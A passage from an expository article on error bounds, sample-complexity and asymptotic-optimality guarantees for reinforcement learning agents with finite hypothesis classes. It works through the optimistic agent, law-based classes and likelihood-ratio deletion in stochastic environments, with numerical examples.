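# Error bounds and convergence guarantees for learning agents with a finite set of hypotheses, and why they do not ensure good performance

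## What the guarantees promise, and how errors are counted

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries to collect as much reward as it can in an unknown environment. The agent can be given a finite list of hypotheses, each a complete description of how the environment might work. It drops a hypothesis when experience refutes it, and plans with those that remain. Theorists have proved two kinds of results about such agents. An error bound limits how many times the agent can act badly over its whole lifetime, and a convergence guarantee concerns how it acts in the long run. Both hold no matter which hypothesis on the list is true. How much either result implies about the agent's reward depends on how "badly" is defined.

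### Actions, rewards and value

At each time step, the agent picks an action from a finite set, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history h is the record of all actions, observations and rewards up to a given time step. A policy π is a rule that specifies the agent's next action for every possible history. A learning algorithm is also a policy, because its next action depends only on the history.

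An environment is a rule that takes the whole history and the latest action and gives the next observation and reward (if it is deterministic) or their probabilities (if it is stochastic). Sunehag and Hutter (2015) study environments this general in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes a Markov decision process, a narrower case in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In the general setting, an action at the first step can affect rewards a million steps later.

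To compare policies one needs a single number for a stream of future rewards. Fix a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and write r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the rewards that follow history h. The value of policy π from h is

V(π, h) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ],

where E is the average over whatever chance is involved. The best achievable value, V∗(h), is the largest V(π, h) that any policy attains from that same history. Both depend on the environment, and below they always refer to the true one, μ. As no reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ).

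The same number, 1/(1−γ), is also the effective horizon, a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10 steps, but the first 10 steps carry only about 65% of the total weight. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses a stricter definition, in which the horizon must be long enough to cover all but a chosen fraction of the weight. Covering 99% takes 44 steps.

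As a small example, again with γ = 0.9, an agent must choose between two doors that lock permanently behind it. The room on the left gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The room on the right gives no reward for two steps and a reward of 1 at every step after that. Going left has the value 0.5 × 10 = 5, and going right has the value 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. So V∗ is 8.1 at the start, and a policy of going left falls short of it by 3.1.

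*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) and several later papers rescale value to lie between 0 and 1. When the weights are powers of γ, this means multiplying by 1−γ. The 8.1 above becomes 0.81, and a tolerance of 0.05 on their scale corresponds to 0.5 on the scale used here.

### Counting mistakes in pure prediction

A lifetime limit on mistakes is easiest to understand when the learner only predicts and its answers change nothing. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) studies a learner that receives a series of examples, answers 0 or 1 to each, and finds out after each answer whether it was right. A single fixed function determines the right answers. The learner does not know this function, but it has a list of N candidates that includes it.

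The halving algorithm keeps every candidate that has agreed with all the right answers so far, and predicts what the majority of them predict. Each time it is wrong, it removes at least half of the remaining candidates. The true function is never removed, so at least one candidate always remains. A list of N candidates can be halved at most log₂ N times before only one is left, so the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes. With 1,024 candidates, it makes at most 10 mistakes in a series of any length, even if an adversary picks the examples.

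Littlestone noted that the bound does not limit how late the mistakes can come. An adversary could repeat one easy example a million times before presenting the hard ones.

Here, the learner's mistake count is exactly how many more mistakes it makes than a predictor that knew the true function from the start, because that predictor would make none. A wrong answer on one example also leaves the learner no worse off on the next.

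### What changes when the learner acts

A learner that acts gets less informative feedback than one that only predicts. Littlestone mentions a class in which each function equals 1 on a single example and 0 on all others. The halving algorithm makes at most one mistake on this class, because it answers 0 until it meets the example where the answer is 1, which identifies the function. A comparable task for an agent is a lock with 1,024 possible codes, one of which opens it. Each failed attempt rules out one code, so an unlucky agent fails 1,023 times. The predictor learns the right answer on every example, but the agent learns only whether the code it tried works, so the predictor's log₂ N bound should not be expected to carry over to agents. The error bounds that Sunehag and Hutter prove for general classes grow in proportion to N, and they note that in general no agent can improve on that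 rate.

The more troublesome change is that the agent's actions affect what it can do later. Suppose the lock jams permanently after three wrong codes. The agent still rules out hypotheses with each attempt, as before, but after the third failure it can no longer use what it has learned.

Littlestone's idea still works for agents if we redefine a mistake. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) make this connection explicitly in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*. They count a mistake at each time step when the agent's policy is appreciably worse than the best one, whether or not the agent predicted anything wrongly.

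### Four kinds of guarantee

Write hₜ for the history that the agent has in fact produced by the time it chooses its action at step t, and pick a tolerance ε > 0. The agent commits an ε-error at step t if

V∗(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) > ε.

Let L(ε) be the number of such steps over the agent's entire, infinite run. A **finite-error bound** is a number B with

L(ε) ≤ B for every environment μ in M,

where M is the hypothesis class, the agent's list. B may depend on ε, on γ and on the size of the list, but it must be the same for all environments on it. What the bound compares, at each step, is the future the agent will get from hₜ with the best future that any policy could get from hₜ.

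Because V(π, hₜ) covers everything the agent will go on to do, a step can be an ε-error even if the action taken there is sensible, because the agent will soon make a mistake. Suppose γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, and an agent collects 1 at every step except one, where it needlessly collects 0. The lost reward lowers the value k steps earlier by 0.9ᵏ, which exceeds 0.5 for k from 0 to 6, so one lost reward produces seven ε-errors. With the same γ and ε, an agent that loses 0.04 at every step forever stays 0.4 below the best value and never commits an ε-error, though it loses 40 units of reward every thousand steps.

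In stochastic environments a fixed ceiling is usually too much to ask. One wrong observation refutes a deterministic hypothesis, but an unlikely observation only makes a stochastic one less credible, and a run of bad luck can mislead any agent for a long time. The usual substitute is a **sample-complexity bound**, also known as a PAC bound (for "probably approximately correct"). In the form that Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, give it, the bound is a number Λ with

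P( L(ε) > Λ ) < δ for every μ in M,

where δ is a small probability of failure that the designer picks. The comparison is the same as before, and only the certainty has gone. For Markov decision processes, Strehl and colleagues require Λ to be at most polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and in 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ). They also say plainly that the definition puts no limit on when the agent acts poorly, or on how poorly it acts at those steps. An ε-error of 0.51 and one of 9 count the same.

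**Asymptotic optimality** drops the numbers altogether. Lattimore and Hutter distinguish two versions. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, for every μ in M,

V∗(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞,

and weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds for the running average of the gap,

(1/n) × Σₜ₌₁ⁿ [ V∗(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) ] → 0 as n → ∞.

The weak version allows infinitely many serious errors, as long as the fraction of time they take up tends to zero. This is deliberate, so that an agent can keep exploring forever at a decreasing rate. In stochastic environments, one must also specify the sense in which the gap converges. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) mainly uses convergence in mean, where the expected gap tends to zero.

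If a single agent has a finite-error bound for every ε > 0, then its gap eventually stays below any given ε, so it is strongly asymptotically optimal and therefore also weakly asymptotically optimal. A sample-complexity bound does not by itself imply either property, because an algorithm may take ε as an input and stay ε below the best value indefinitely.

A **regret bound** is a different kind of thing. The regret of policy π after m steps is

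R(m) = max over π′ of E[ r₁ + … + rₘ under π′ ] − E[ r₁ + … + rₘ under π ],

where the rewards now run from the very first step and carry no discount. The rival policy π′ may be whichever one is best for the true environment over those m steps. A typical guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than m, so that R(m)/m → 0 and the agent's average reward approaches that of the informed rival.

All four guarantees either include the condition "for every μ in M" or need it to be useful to a designer who does not know μ. They therefore rest on the truth-in-class assumption, that the real environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. In the halving argument, the error count stops at log₂ N because the true function is on the list, so the list never becomes empty. The blog post *Binomial Weighting* remarks of the halving algorithm that one cannot generally hope for a perfect hypothesis, but the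 results below require one unless otherwise stated.

### Two benchmarks

Finite-error bounds, sample-complexity bounds and asymptotic optimality all compare the agent's performance with V∗(hₜ), the value of the best continuation of the history the agent has produced. Regret compares it with the performance of a policy that knew the environment and acted well from the first step. These benchmarks can differ greatly for an agent, because its early actions can limit what it can achieve later. The distinction doesn't matter in Littlestone's prediction problem, where the same right answers remain available whatever the learner has predicted before.

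In the two-door example, the agent that goes left is 3.1 below the best value at the first step, which is an ε-error for any ε under 3.1. From the second step on, it is in a locked room that gives a reward of 0.5 per step whatever it does. The best achievable value and the agent's value are then both 5, so the gap stays at zero and the agent makes only one ε-error in its lifetime. It is strongly asymptotically optimal in this environment, and its average gap after 1,000 steps is 0.0031. But by then it has collected 500 units of reward, while the policy that goes right has collected 998. The agent's regret is 498 and grows by 0.5 with each further step.

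An agent can also have low regret and still make infinitely many errors. Leike and colleagues describe an agent with two levers, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0, which pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. By step 1,000 it has pulled the bad lever ten times, so its regret is only 10. But at each of those steps its value is at least 1 below the best, so for any ε under 1 the number of ε-errors grows without limit, and the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Neither measure is therefore always stricter than the other. Low regret is easier to achieve when mistakes lose little reward and have no lasting effect, while a low error count is easier when one early mistake does permanent damage.

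No meaningful regret bound is available for general environments, though a designer who wants reward would presumably prefer one. An agent can fall into a trap, a situation that it cannot leave and in which the best achievable value is permanently lower, before it has any evidence that the trap is there. Worst-case regret then grows in proportion to time, as Leike and colleagues point out. Lattimore and colleagues likewise observe that results for undiscounted reward need an assumption that rules out traps, and they use discounted reward and error counts partly to avoid making one. The history-relative benchmark is a weaker standard, but guarantees can be proved for it.

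Judging an agent only by the options it still has is a weaker standard, but it separates whether the agent learns from whether it was lucky. An agent that goes through the wrong door because it has no information has not failed to learn. Strehl and colleagues defend their definition by arguing that it captures the essence of measuring learning.

Sunehag and Hutter value their error bounds because an agent that satisfies them learns well from its experience, but they warn in their abstract that the bounds "do not directly guarantee good performance". They note that an agent with the opportunity to destroy itself can become optimal at every later step by doing so. They add that no agent can guarantee good performance in a fully general setting, so a better algorithm would not remove the problem. The remaining questions are how badly an agent can do while satisfying such a bound, and what we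 must assume about the environment, or add to the agent, before we can infer anything about reward from a small number of errors.

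## The optimistic agent in a finite class of deterministic environments

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, described a simple agent with a finite error bound for any finite list of deterministic environments, however long their memory and however unusual their rules. Their 2015 article slightly tightened the bound and added several extensions. The short proof also shows that every error falls within a limited stretch of time just before the agent discovers that its current hypothesis is false.

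### The algorithm

Because a single wrong prediction refutes a deterministic hypothesis, the agent can delete it for good.

From here on, V(π, h; ν) is the value that policy π would have from history h if hypothesis ν were true. V(π, h) and V∗(h), without a ν, still refer to the true environment μ. The agent works like this:

1. Among all policies and all hypotheses still on the list, find the pair (π∗, ν∗) with the highest V(π, h; ν), where h is the history so far. In the 2012 version, ties go to the hypothesis that comes first on the list.
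2. Take the action that π∗ prescribes, and receive an observation and a reward.
3. Delete every hypothesis that predicted a different observation or reward.
4. If ν∗ is still on the list, return to step 2 and keep following π∗. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The agent is optimistic only in step 1, where it chooses the most favorable hypothesis instead of averaging over all its hypotheses or choosing the most likely one. It then acts as if that hypothesis were true until a prediction fails. The search over all policies in step 1 is usually far too large for any computer, but the theorems concern only the number of errors, not computing time.

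Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 is at a machine that gives a reward of 0.3 at every step. A corridor next to the machine takes ten steps to walk, gives no reward and leads to a room. The room gives a reward of 1 at every step under hypothesis A and 0 under hypothesis B. The agent sees which hypothesis is true on its tenth step, and it can go back to using the machine at any time without losing a step. Staying at the machine has a value of 0.3 × 10 = 3 under both hypotheses. Walking to the room and staying there has a value of 0.9¹⁰ × 10 ≈ 3.49 under A, so the optimistic agent picks A and walks. If B is true, the agent sees that the room gives no reward, deletes A and uses the machine from then on.

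An agent that picked B instead would stay at the machine. Nothing it saw there would ever conflict with B, even if A were true, and in that case it would remain about 0.49 below the best value forever. This is why the agent has to choose the surviving hypothesis with the highest value. If that hypothesis is too optimistic, acting on it will reveal the error, which may never happen with one that is too pessimistic.

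### Why the agent ends up acting optimally

Theorem 27 in the 2015 article concerns what happens eventually. For every environment μ in the finite class M, there is a time T such that

V(π, hₜ) = V∗(hₜ) for all t ≥ T,

where π is the agent's own policy. From T onward the gap is exactly zero, which is more than strong asymptotic optimality requires.

The first part of the proof is a counting argument. The agent never deletes the true environment, because that environment predicts everything correctly. The list is finite and deletions are permanent, so there must be a last deletion. After it, the agent never returns to step 1 and follows the same plan π∗ under the same hypothesis ν∗ forever.

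The agent may have chosen that pair long before the last deletion, though, so we need to know that the pair still has the highest value among the survivors. This depends on how the agent discounts. With geometric weights, an agent that learns nothing unexpected never wants to revise its plan. Other weights do not have this property. Suppose an agent multiplies a reward k steps away by 1/(k+1) instead of 0.9ᵏ, and must choose between 0.6 at some step and 1 at the step after. Five steps before the choice, it intends to wait for the 1, because 1/7 ≈ 0.14 is more than 0.6/6 = 0.10. When the choice arrives, it takes the 0.6, because the 1 is now worth only 1/2. With weights 0.9ᵏ, the comparison is always 0.6 against 0.9, at any distance. An agent that kept reversing its plans could turn back halfway down every corridor and never refute any hypothesis.

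Sunehag and Hutter state the property as a lemma. If the agent chooses (π∗, ν∗) at step t and follows π∗ until a later step s, and ν∗ is still on the list at s, then no other pair has a higher value at s. To prove it, suppose that some surviving hypothesis ν′ and policy π′ did have a higher value at s. Let C be the discounted sum of the rewards the agent received between t and s. Then

V(π∗, hₜ; ν∗) = C + γˢ⁻ᵗ V(π∗, hₛ; ν∗).

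Now consider the plan of following π∗ until s and π′ afterwards. Since ν′ has also survived, it predicted the same rewards between t and s, so the value of this combined plan at step t under ν′ is

C + γˢ⁻ᵗ V(π′, hₛ; ν′),

which is larger. But ν′ was already on the list at step t, and the agent would then have chosen ν′ and the combined plan over (π∗, ν∗). So no such pair exists.

The theorem now follows in one line. After the last deletion,

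V(π, hₜ) = V(π∗, hₜ) = V(π∗, hₜ; ν∗) ≥ V∗(hₜ).

The first equality holds because the agent follows π∗ from now on. The second holds because ν∗ makes no more wrong predictions, so the agent receives the rewards that ν∗ predicts. The inequality holds because (π∗, ν∗) has the highest value of any pair, and the truth-in-class assumption ensures that the true environment μ with its own best policy is one of the pairs. Since no policy can do better than V∗, the two ends of the line are equal. Without μ on the list, the agent would still receive the rewards that ν∗ predicts, but another policy might have earned more in μ.

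The surviving hypothesis need not be true. Suppose an agent collects a reward of 0.7 per step in one room and has never entered the room next door. It follows a hypothesis in which the reward next door is 0.5, but the true reward there is 0. The agent has no reason to look, so it never discovers the mistake, but it loses no reward by staying where it is. A mistake of this kind cannot last if it makes the agent miss a higher reward. If the reward next door were 0.9, the true environment, which is still among the remaining hypotheses, would have a higher value than the hypothesis the agent is following, so the agent would follow the true one instead.

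The hypotheses left at the end therefore agree about everything on the path the agent actually takes, but they may disagree about everything else. Sunehag and Hutter remark that looking left instead of right might expose a difference between two remaining hypotheses, and that going left might lead to a completely different future. The agent may never learn what its environment is like, even though it learns how to act well from where it is.

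The theorem also gives no date for T. Like the last mistake in Littlestone's prediction problem, the last deletion can come arbitrarily late.

### Counting the errors

Although T has no ceiling, the number of errors before it does. The argument for Theorem 29, the finite-error bound, starts by cutting off the distant future. Let d be the number of steps after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most ε from the present. Rewards of 1 at every step from then on would be worth γᵈ/(1−γ), so we set this equal to ε and solve:

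d = ln(ε(1−γ)) / ln γ.

Both logarithms are negative when ε is below 1/(1−γ), so d is positive. A larger ε needs no bound, since no gap can exceed 1/(1−γ).

Now take any step t at which the agent's current hypothesis ν∗ will predict the next d observations and rewards correctly. The agent will follow π∗ throughout those d steps and collect the rewards that ν∗ predicts. Write S for their discounted sum. Then

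V(π, hₜ) ≥ S ≥ V(π∗, hₜ; ν∗) − ε ≥ V∗(hₜ) − ε.

The first inequality holds because the rewards it leaves out, those after the d steps, cannot be negative. The second holds because the rewards ν∗ predicts after those d steps add at most ε to the value. The third follows from optimism and the lemma, which ensures that a pair chosen earlier still has the highest value. So step t is not an ε-error.

An ε-error can therefore occur only in the d steps leading up to an observation that refutes the hypothesis the agent is following. Each such refutation removes at least one false hypothesis, and there are at most |M| − 1 of those. Hence

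L(ε) ≤ (|M| − 1) × (−ln(ε(1−γ))) / (1−γ).

The derivation gives −ln γ in the denominator of this formula. Replacing it with 1−γ makes the formula easier to read and the bound slightly larger, since −ln γ ≥ 1−γ. The factor |M| − 1 improves on the |M| in the 2012 paper, because the agent never refutes the true environment.

With ten hypotheses, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, log(ε(1−γ)) = log 0.01 ≈ −4.605. Each refutation then accounts for at most 4.605/0.1 ≈ 46 errors, so nine refutations account for at most about 414. Without the simplification, d is 43.7, which rounds up to 44 steps and lowers the bound to 9 × 44 = 396 errors.

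The bound is much more sensitive to the horizon than to the tolerance. Reducing ε to one millionth raises the bound only from 414 to about 1,451. Making the horizon ten times as long, with γ = 0.99, raises it tenfold to about 4,145 if the tolerance stays at 1% of the highest possible value, which is now ε = 1. The bound grows without limit as ε goes to zero, so Sunehag and Hutter need a separate proof that the agent eventually becomes exactly optimal.

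In the corridor example with B true, the errors occur where the proof implies they would. With m steps of the corridor left, the agent's value is 3 × (1 − 0.9ᵐ) below the best value, because it could have spent those steps using the machine. The gap is about 1.95 at the start of the walk and 0.3 on the last step, so all ten steps are errors at ε = 0.1. The errors stop when the agent sees the empty room. The bound for two hypotheses is 46, more than four times the actual count.

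The general bound assumes that the agent follows every false hypothesis in turn and that each is refuted separately. Often one observation refutes many hypotheses at once. Theorem 29 covers this case too, because it first states the bound in terms of K, the number of refutations that actually happen, which may be much smaller than |M| − 1.

### Agents that change plans between refutations

Sunehag and Hutter call the agent above conservative because it keeps its hypothesis for as long as it can. A liberal agent repeats step 1 at every time step and may switch whenever several pairs tie for the highest value. The conservative agent is a special case of the liberal agent, since the lemma guarantees that no other pair ever has a higher value than its current one.

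Geometric discounting prevents a liberal agent from endlessly switching between two equally attractive plans. Suppose two corridors each lead to a room ten steps away and look equally good, and the agent takes one step into the left one. The left room is now nine steps away and the right room is still ten, so the left plan is better and an optimistic agent has to continue with it. The agent may switch only when the new plan is at least as good from its current position.

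A short calculation turns this into a proof. Let U(h) be the highest value that any policy has under any hypothesis still on the list. The agent takes the first action of a plan with this value. If the hypothesis behind the plan correctly predicts the next observation and the next reward r, then it stays on the list, and the rest of the plan is worth no more than U at the next step. So

U(hₜ) ≤ r + γ U(hₜ₊₁).

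Applying this d times shows that U(hₜ) is at most the discounted sum of the next d rewards plus γᵈ/(1−γ) = ε. The agent therefore collects at least U(hₜ) − ε, which is at least V∗(hₜ) − ε. This holds whether the agent used one hypothesis for all d steps or a different one at each step, provided that no hypothesis made a wrong prediction while in use. The same bound follows, with the same number of refutations.

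Sunehag and Hutter prove this differently. They construct an environment that, at each step, behaves like the hypothesis the liberal agent is using at that step. The liberal agent is then a conservative agent that believes in this composite environment, and an observation refutes the composite exactly when it refutes the hypothesis in use. The extension to liberal agents becomes essential for stochastic hypotheses, which can stop being the most optimistic without being refuted.

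### Why the bound grows with the number of hypotheses

The bound here is proportional to N − 1, far above the halving algorithm's log₂ N, and no better proof would close the gap, for the same reason as with the lock and its codes. Suppose there are N doors and N hypotheses, and the agent opens one door per step. Under hypothesis k, door k always gives reward 1 and the others always give 0. Each door that gives 0 refutes only one hypothesis, so for any fixed search order, the agent fails N − 1 times in the environment where the rewarding door comes last. If it searches in random order, it still fails (N − 1)/2 times on average.

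With γ = 0.9, the best value is 10 at every step, because the door that gives the reward is always available. An agent that will fail m ≥ 1 times before choosing that door has a value of 0.9ᵐ × 10, which is at least 1 below the best. Each failure therefore counts as an error for any ε below 1, so no agent with a fixed search order can have an upper bound on its errors below N − 1.

Lattimore and colleagues prove a similar result for stochastic environments. They consider a class of N environments with N actions, where a different action is slightly better than the rest in each environment, and show that the number of errors must grow in proportion to N.

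With ten doors the agent makes at most nine errors, far fewer than the 414 that the bound allows. The bound is larger because it includes a horizon factor, which matters when a hypothesis takes time to test. Suppose the agent instead faces ten corridors, each twenty steps long. Exactly one leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other nine rooms are empty. The agent sees whether a room gives a reward on the twentieth step of its corridor, and from anywhere it can take the first step of any corridor. While the agent is in a wrong corridor, its best option is to start down the right one, which is worth 0.9²⁰ × 10 ≈ 1.22. Even on the last step of the last wrong corridor, the agent's value is 0.12 below this, and on earlier steps the gap is larger. In the worst case, all 9 × 20 = 180 steps in the wrong corridors are therefore errors at ε = 0.1. The bound is only about 2.3 times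 this number, so it is fairly tight for classes like this one.

These examples show that some classes are hard for every agent. In other classes an agent can learn much faster, but optimism may prevent it from doing so. Suppose we add a sign to the N doors that shows the number of the door with the reward. Reading it takes one step and gives no reward, so an agent that reads the sign makes at most one mistake. The optimistic agent never reads it, and with 1,024 doors it may open 1,023 wrong ones. Under hypothesis 7, for example, door 7 has the reward, so the best policy is to open it at once without reading the sign. The sign is useful only to an agent that takes its own uncertainty into account when it plans, and the optimistic agent plans as though it had none.

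Optimistic algorithms for much narrower problems also have this weakness. *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (2021) constructs a Markov decision process with deterministic transitions and only one random reward, which the agent plays over many separate episodes. Every algorithm of a common optimistic type has an expected regret of order S·log(1/δ)/ε in this process, where S is the number of states, δ is the algorithm's confidence parameter and ε is a small quantity in the construction. Regret of order log(K)/ε over K episodes is asymptotically possible, so with δ = 1/K the optimistic algorithms are worse by a factor of S.

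### Environments built from laws

A bound proportional to the number of hypotheses is of little practical use, because natural classes are very large. For example, if an observation consists of twenty binary features with unknown but fixed values, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible environments. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 as before, the bound allows about 48 million errors.

But an agent doesn't need to test a million combinations one at a time to learn twenty fixed values. If it observes that feature 7 is 1, it can rule out every environment in which feature 7 is 0, which is half of the list. Sunehag and Hutter build this kind of reasoning into the agent with what they call laws. They treat each observation as a list of features, one of which is the reward. A law uses the history and the latest action to predict some or all features of the next observation, and in some situations it may predict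 none.

A set of laws must be complete and coherent to define a full environment. It is complete if at least one law predicts each feature in every situation, and coherent if no two laws ever predict different values for the same feature in the same situation. Such a set determines every observation, so it defines exactly one environment. The hypothesis class consists of all the environments defined by complete and coherent subsets of a given set of laws T.

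Coherence allows the agent to delete laws. If laws in the same environment could contradict each other, the environment would need a further rule to choose between them and would follow any given law only some of the time. A failed prediction would then refute that combination of laws without refuting the individual law.

The agent is the same optimist as before, except that it deletes refuted laws, and each deletion removes every environment that relies on the law. Whenever an observation refutes the agent's hypothesis, it refutes at least one law. The laws that make up the true environment always survive, and there are at least l of them, where l is the smallest number of laws that form a complete environment. The agent can therefore be wrong at most |T| − l times. By the argument of the previous bound, which Sunehag and Hutter carry over as Theorem 36,

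L(ε) ≤ (|T| − l) × (−ln(ε(1−γ))) / (1−γ).

For the twenty features we need 40 laws, one for each possible value of each feature, and every complete environment uses 20 of them. The error bound falls from about 48 million to 20 × 46.05 ≈ 921.

The twenty features illustrate only the counting, because their values do not depend on what the agent does and so it cannot make an error. In a version where actions matter, there are twenty levers, and each always gives reward 0 or always gives reward 1. There are again 1,048,576 environments and 40 laws, such as "lever 7 gives 1", which predicts the reward when the agent pulls lever 7 and predicts nothing otherwise. The optimistic agent pulls a lever that might give 1. If the reward is 0, it deletes one law, which rules out half of the remaining environments. If the reward is 1, it keeps pulling that lever forever. The agent pulls at most 19 bad levers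 before a good one if a good one exists, and if none exists, no action is an error.

Each failure halves the list, much as in the halving algorithm, and 20 is log₂ of 1,048,576. This is consistent with the result for N doors, where there are only as many hypotheses as doors to try, so describing them through laws saves nothing. The levers give a million hypotheses, but the agent has only twenty levers to try. The number of things the agent must try is a better guide to the difficulty of a class than the number of hypotheses in it.

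Any class can be described by laws, because each environment can serve as a single law that predicts everything. Then l = 1, and the formula gives |M| − 1 again. The law-based bound is therefore never worse than the original, and how much better it is depends on how much structure the environments share.

Different Markov decision processes can have many transitions in common. Consider the class with ten states, four actions, known rewards and deterministic but unknown transitions. Each of the 40 pairs of state and action has ten possible next states, so the class contains 10⁴⁰ environments. But only 400 laws of the form "in state 3, action 2 leads to state 8" are needed to describe them all. Each environment uses 40 of these laws, so at most 360 can be refuted, and the bound is 360 × 46.05, or about 16,600 errors. This is still loose, because trying an action in a state shows where it leads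 and refutes all nine wrong laws for that pair at once. The agent can therefore mispredict a transition at most 40 times, which lowers the bound to about 1,840 errors. Lattimore and colleagues make the same criticism of their own bound for stochastic environments, which grows exponentially with the number of states when applied to Markov decision processes, although the true dependence is at most quadratic.

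Sunehag and Hutter argue that classes with far fewer laws than environments are the only realistic option for a practical general agent. They see a resemblance to learning classifier systems, an older family of programs that combine many small predictors, each covering a limited range of situations. Their companion paper, *Using Localization and Factorization to Reduce the Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2015), extends laws to stochastic environments and proposes the number of laws as a natural measure of a class's complexity.

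Another reason a long list of hypotheses may not be hard to learn is that the agent may consider most of them very improbable from the start. *Entropic Regret I Deterministic MDPs*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, improves on an earlier regret bound that grew as a power of the number of hypotheses. The new bound depends on the entropy of the agent's prior, which measures how widely the agent spreads its initial beliefs, and on a second quantity that reflects how hard the class is to predict. For N equally probable hypotheses, the entropy is only log N. Entropy alone cannot be enough, because an agent facing the N doors may forgo N − 1 units of reward. In such classes, the second quantity must be large enough to account for the rest of the loss.

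According to the follow-up post, *Dimensional Regret Without Resets*, the bound shrinks as the square root of 1−γ if the agent regularly starts afresh, but only as the cube root if it never does. Ignoring constants, these are about 0.03 and 0.1 for γ = 0.999. Like other regret bounds, this bound limits lost reward directly but requires an environment without traps.

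## Stochastic environments: dropping hypotheses on statistical evidence

In a stochastic environment, experience may never strictly refute a false hypothesis. Suppose a machine pays 1 or 0 at random, and the chance of a 1 is 0.8 under hypothesis A but is actually 0.5. Even a hundred 0s in a row would be possible under A, though extremely unlikely, so no series of results can contradict A.

The agent therefore needs a rule for deciding when a hypothesis is too implausible to keep, but such a rule can also drop the true environment after a run of unlikely observations. Sunehag and Hutter prove that with their rule the agent eventually acts well, but they don't bound the number of errors it makes first. Lattimore and colleagues use a different rule and prove an upper bound on the number of errors, although the bound is very high.

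### Comparing likelihoods

Write ν(h) for the probability that hypothesis ν gives to the observations and rewards in history h, taking the agent's actions as given. Sunehag and Hutter's agent has a threshold z between 0 and 1, and deletes ν as soon as

ν(hₜ) / max ν̃(hₜ) ≤ z,

where the maximum is over all hypotheses ν̃ in M. With z = 0.01, a hypothesis goes when some other hypothesis makes the agent's experience at least a hundred times as probable.

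In the machine example, each payout multiplies the ratio of A's likelihood to the true hypothesis's by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. One payout and one failure bring the ratio down to 0.64, and eleven of each bring it down to about 0.007, so in a typical run the agent deletes A after about 22 steps. If A had put the chance of a payout at 0.55, one payout and one failure would only bring the ratio down to 0.99, and the agent would take about 920 steps to delete it.

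Except in how it drops hypotheses, the agent works like the liberal optimist of the deterministic case. The conservative version cannot be used here, because a few unlucky outcomes can make a hypothesis less attractive than its rivals long before they make it implausible.

### Why the true environment usually survives

Theorem 37 in the 2015 article says that, with probability at least 1 − z(|M| − 1), there is for every ε > 0 a time T such that

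V(π, hₜ) > V∗(hₜ) − ε for all t ≥ T.

With ten hypotheses and z = 0.01, this probability is 1 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.91. In the remaining runs (at most 9%), the agent may delete the true environment, in which case the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

The risk of ever deleting the true hypothesis stays bounded, even though an infinite run offers infinitely many chances for bad luck. This follows from an inequality that Joseph Doob proved about fair games. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar, makes only fair bets and cannot borrow. The chance that he ever reaches 100 dollars is at most 1%. If it were higher, he could stop on reaching 100 dollars, and his expected wealth would exceed one dollar, which is impossible with fair bets.

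When μ is the true environment, the ratio ν(hₜ)/μ(hₜ) behaves like the gambler's wealth. It starts at 1. In the machine example, each step multiplies it by 1.6 or 0.4 with equal probability, and the average of these is 1. The same holds in general. If x is the next observation and reward, the ratio is multiplied by ν(x)/μ(x) with probability μ(x), so the average factor is

Σₓ μ(x) × ν(x)/μ(x) = Σₓ ν(x) = 1,

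or less than 1 if ν allows outcomes that μ rules out. It doesn't matter how the agent picks its actions, just as it doesn't matter which fair bets the gambler picks.

The agent deletes μ only if some false hypothesis reaches a ratio of 1/z. By Doob's inequality, each false hypothesis does so with probability at most z. There are |M| − 1 false hypotheses, so the agent deletes μ with probability at most (|M| − 1)z.

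The theorem allows any threshold z between 0 and 1, but it guarantees nothing when z(|M| − 1) is 1 or more, for example with 101 hypotheses and z = 0.01. A lower threshold delays deletion only a little. With ten hypotheses, lowering z from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the guaranteed probability from 0.91 to 0.991, and the typical time to delete A rises only from 22 steps to 32.

### Why false survivors do little harm

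Some false hypotheses may never be dropped, so the proof has to show that they eventually stop misleading the agent. It does this using Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem on the "merging of opinions".

The theorem measures disagreement by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two hypotheses give to the same event. The event may concern the whole future, such as "the machine pays at least once in every thousand steps from now on". Let P be the true probabilities and Q those of a hypothesis. If every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P, then the total variation distance between their predictions, given the history so far, tends to zero with P-probability 1. This is called merging with the truth.

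Economists also use a weaker notion that concerns only predictions of the next observation. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) attributes it to Kalai and Lehrer. The strong version is more convenient here because value depends on all future rewards.

The condition on events of probability zero is a serious restriction, and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that it is essentially necessary for merging. The agent's false hypotheses will often violate it. For example, the event that the machine pays half of the time in the long run has probability 1 in truth and probability 0 under A. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, therefore proves a version that applies to any P and Q. With P-probability 1, one of two things happens:

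- the likelihood ratio Q(hₜ)/P(hₜ) tends to zero, or
- Q merges with P.

The proof considers only the runs on which the ratio has a positive limit. If these runs have positive probability, P conditioned on them satisfies the assumption of the original theorem, so Q merges with the conditioned P. The conditioned P also merges with P, so Q and P merge on those runs.

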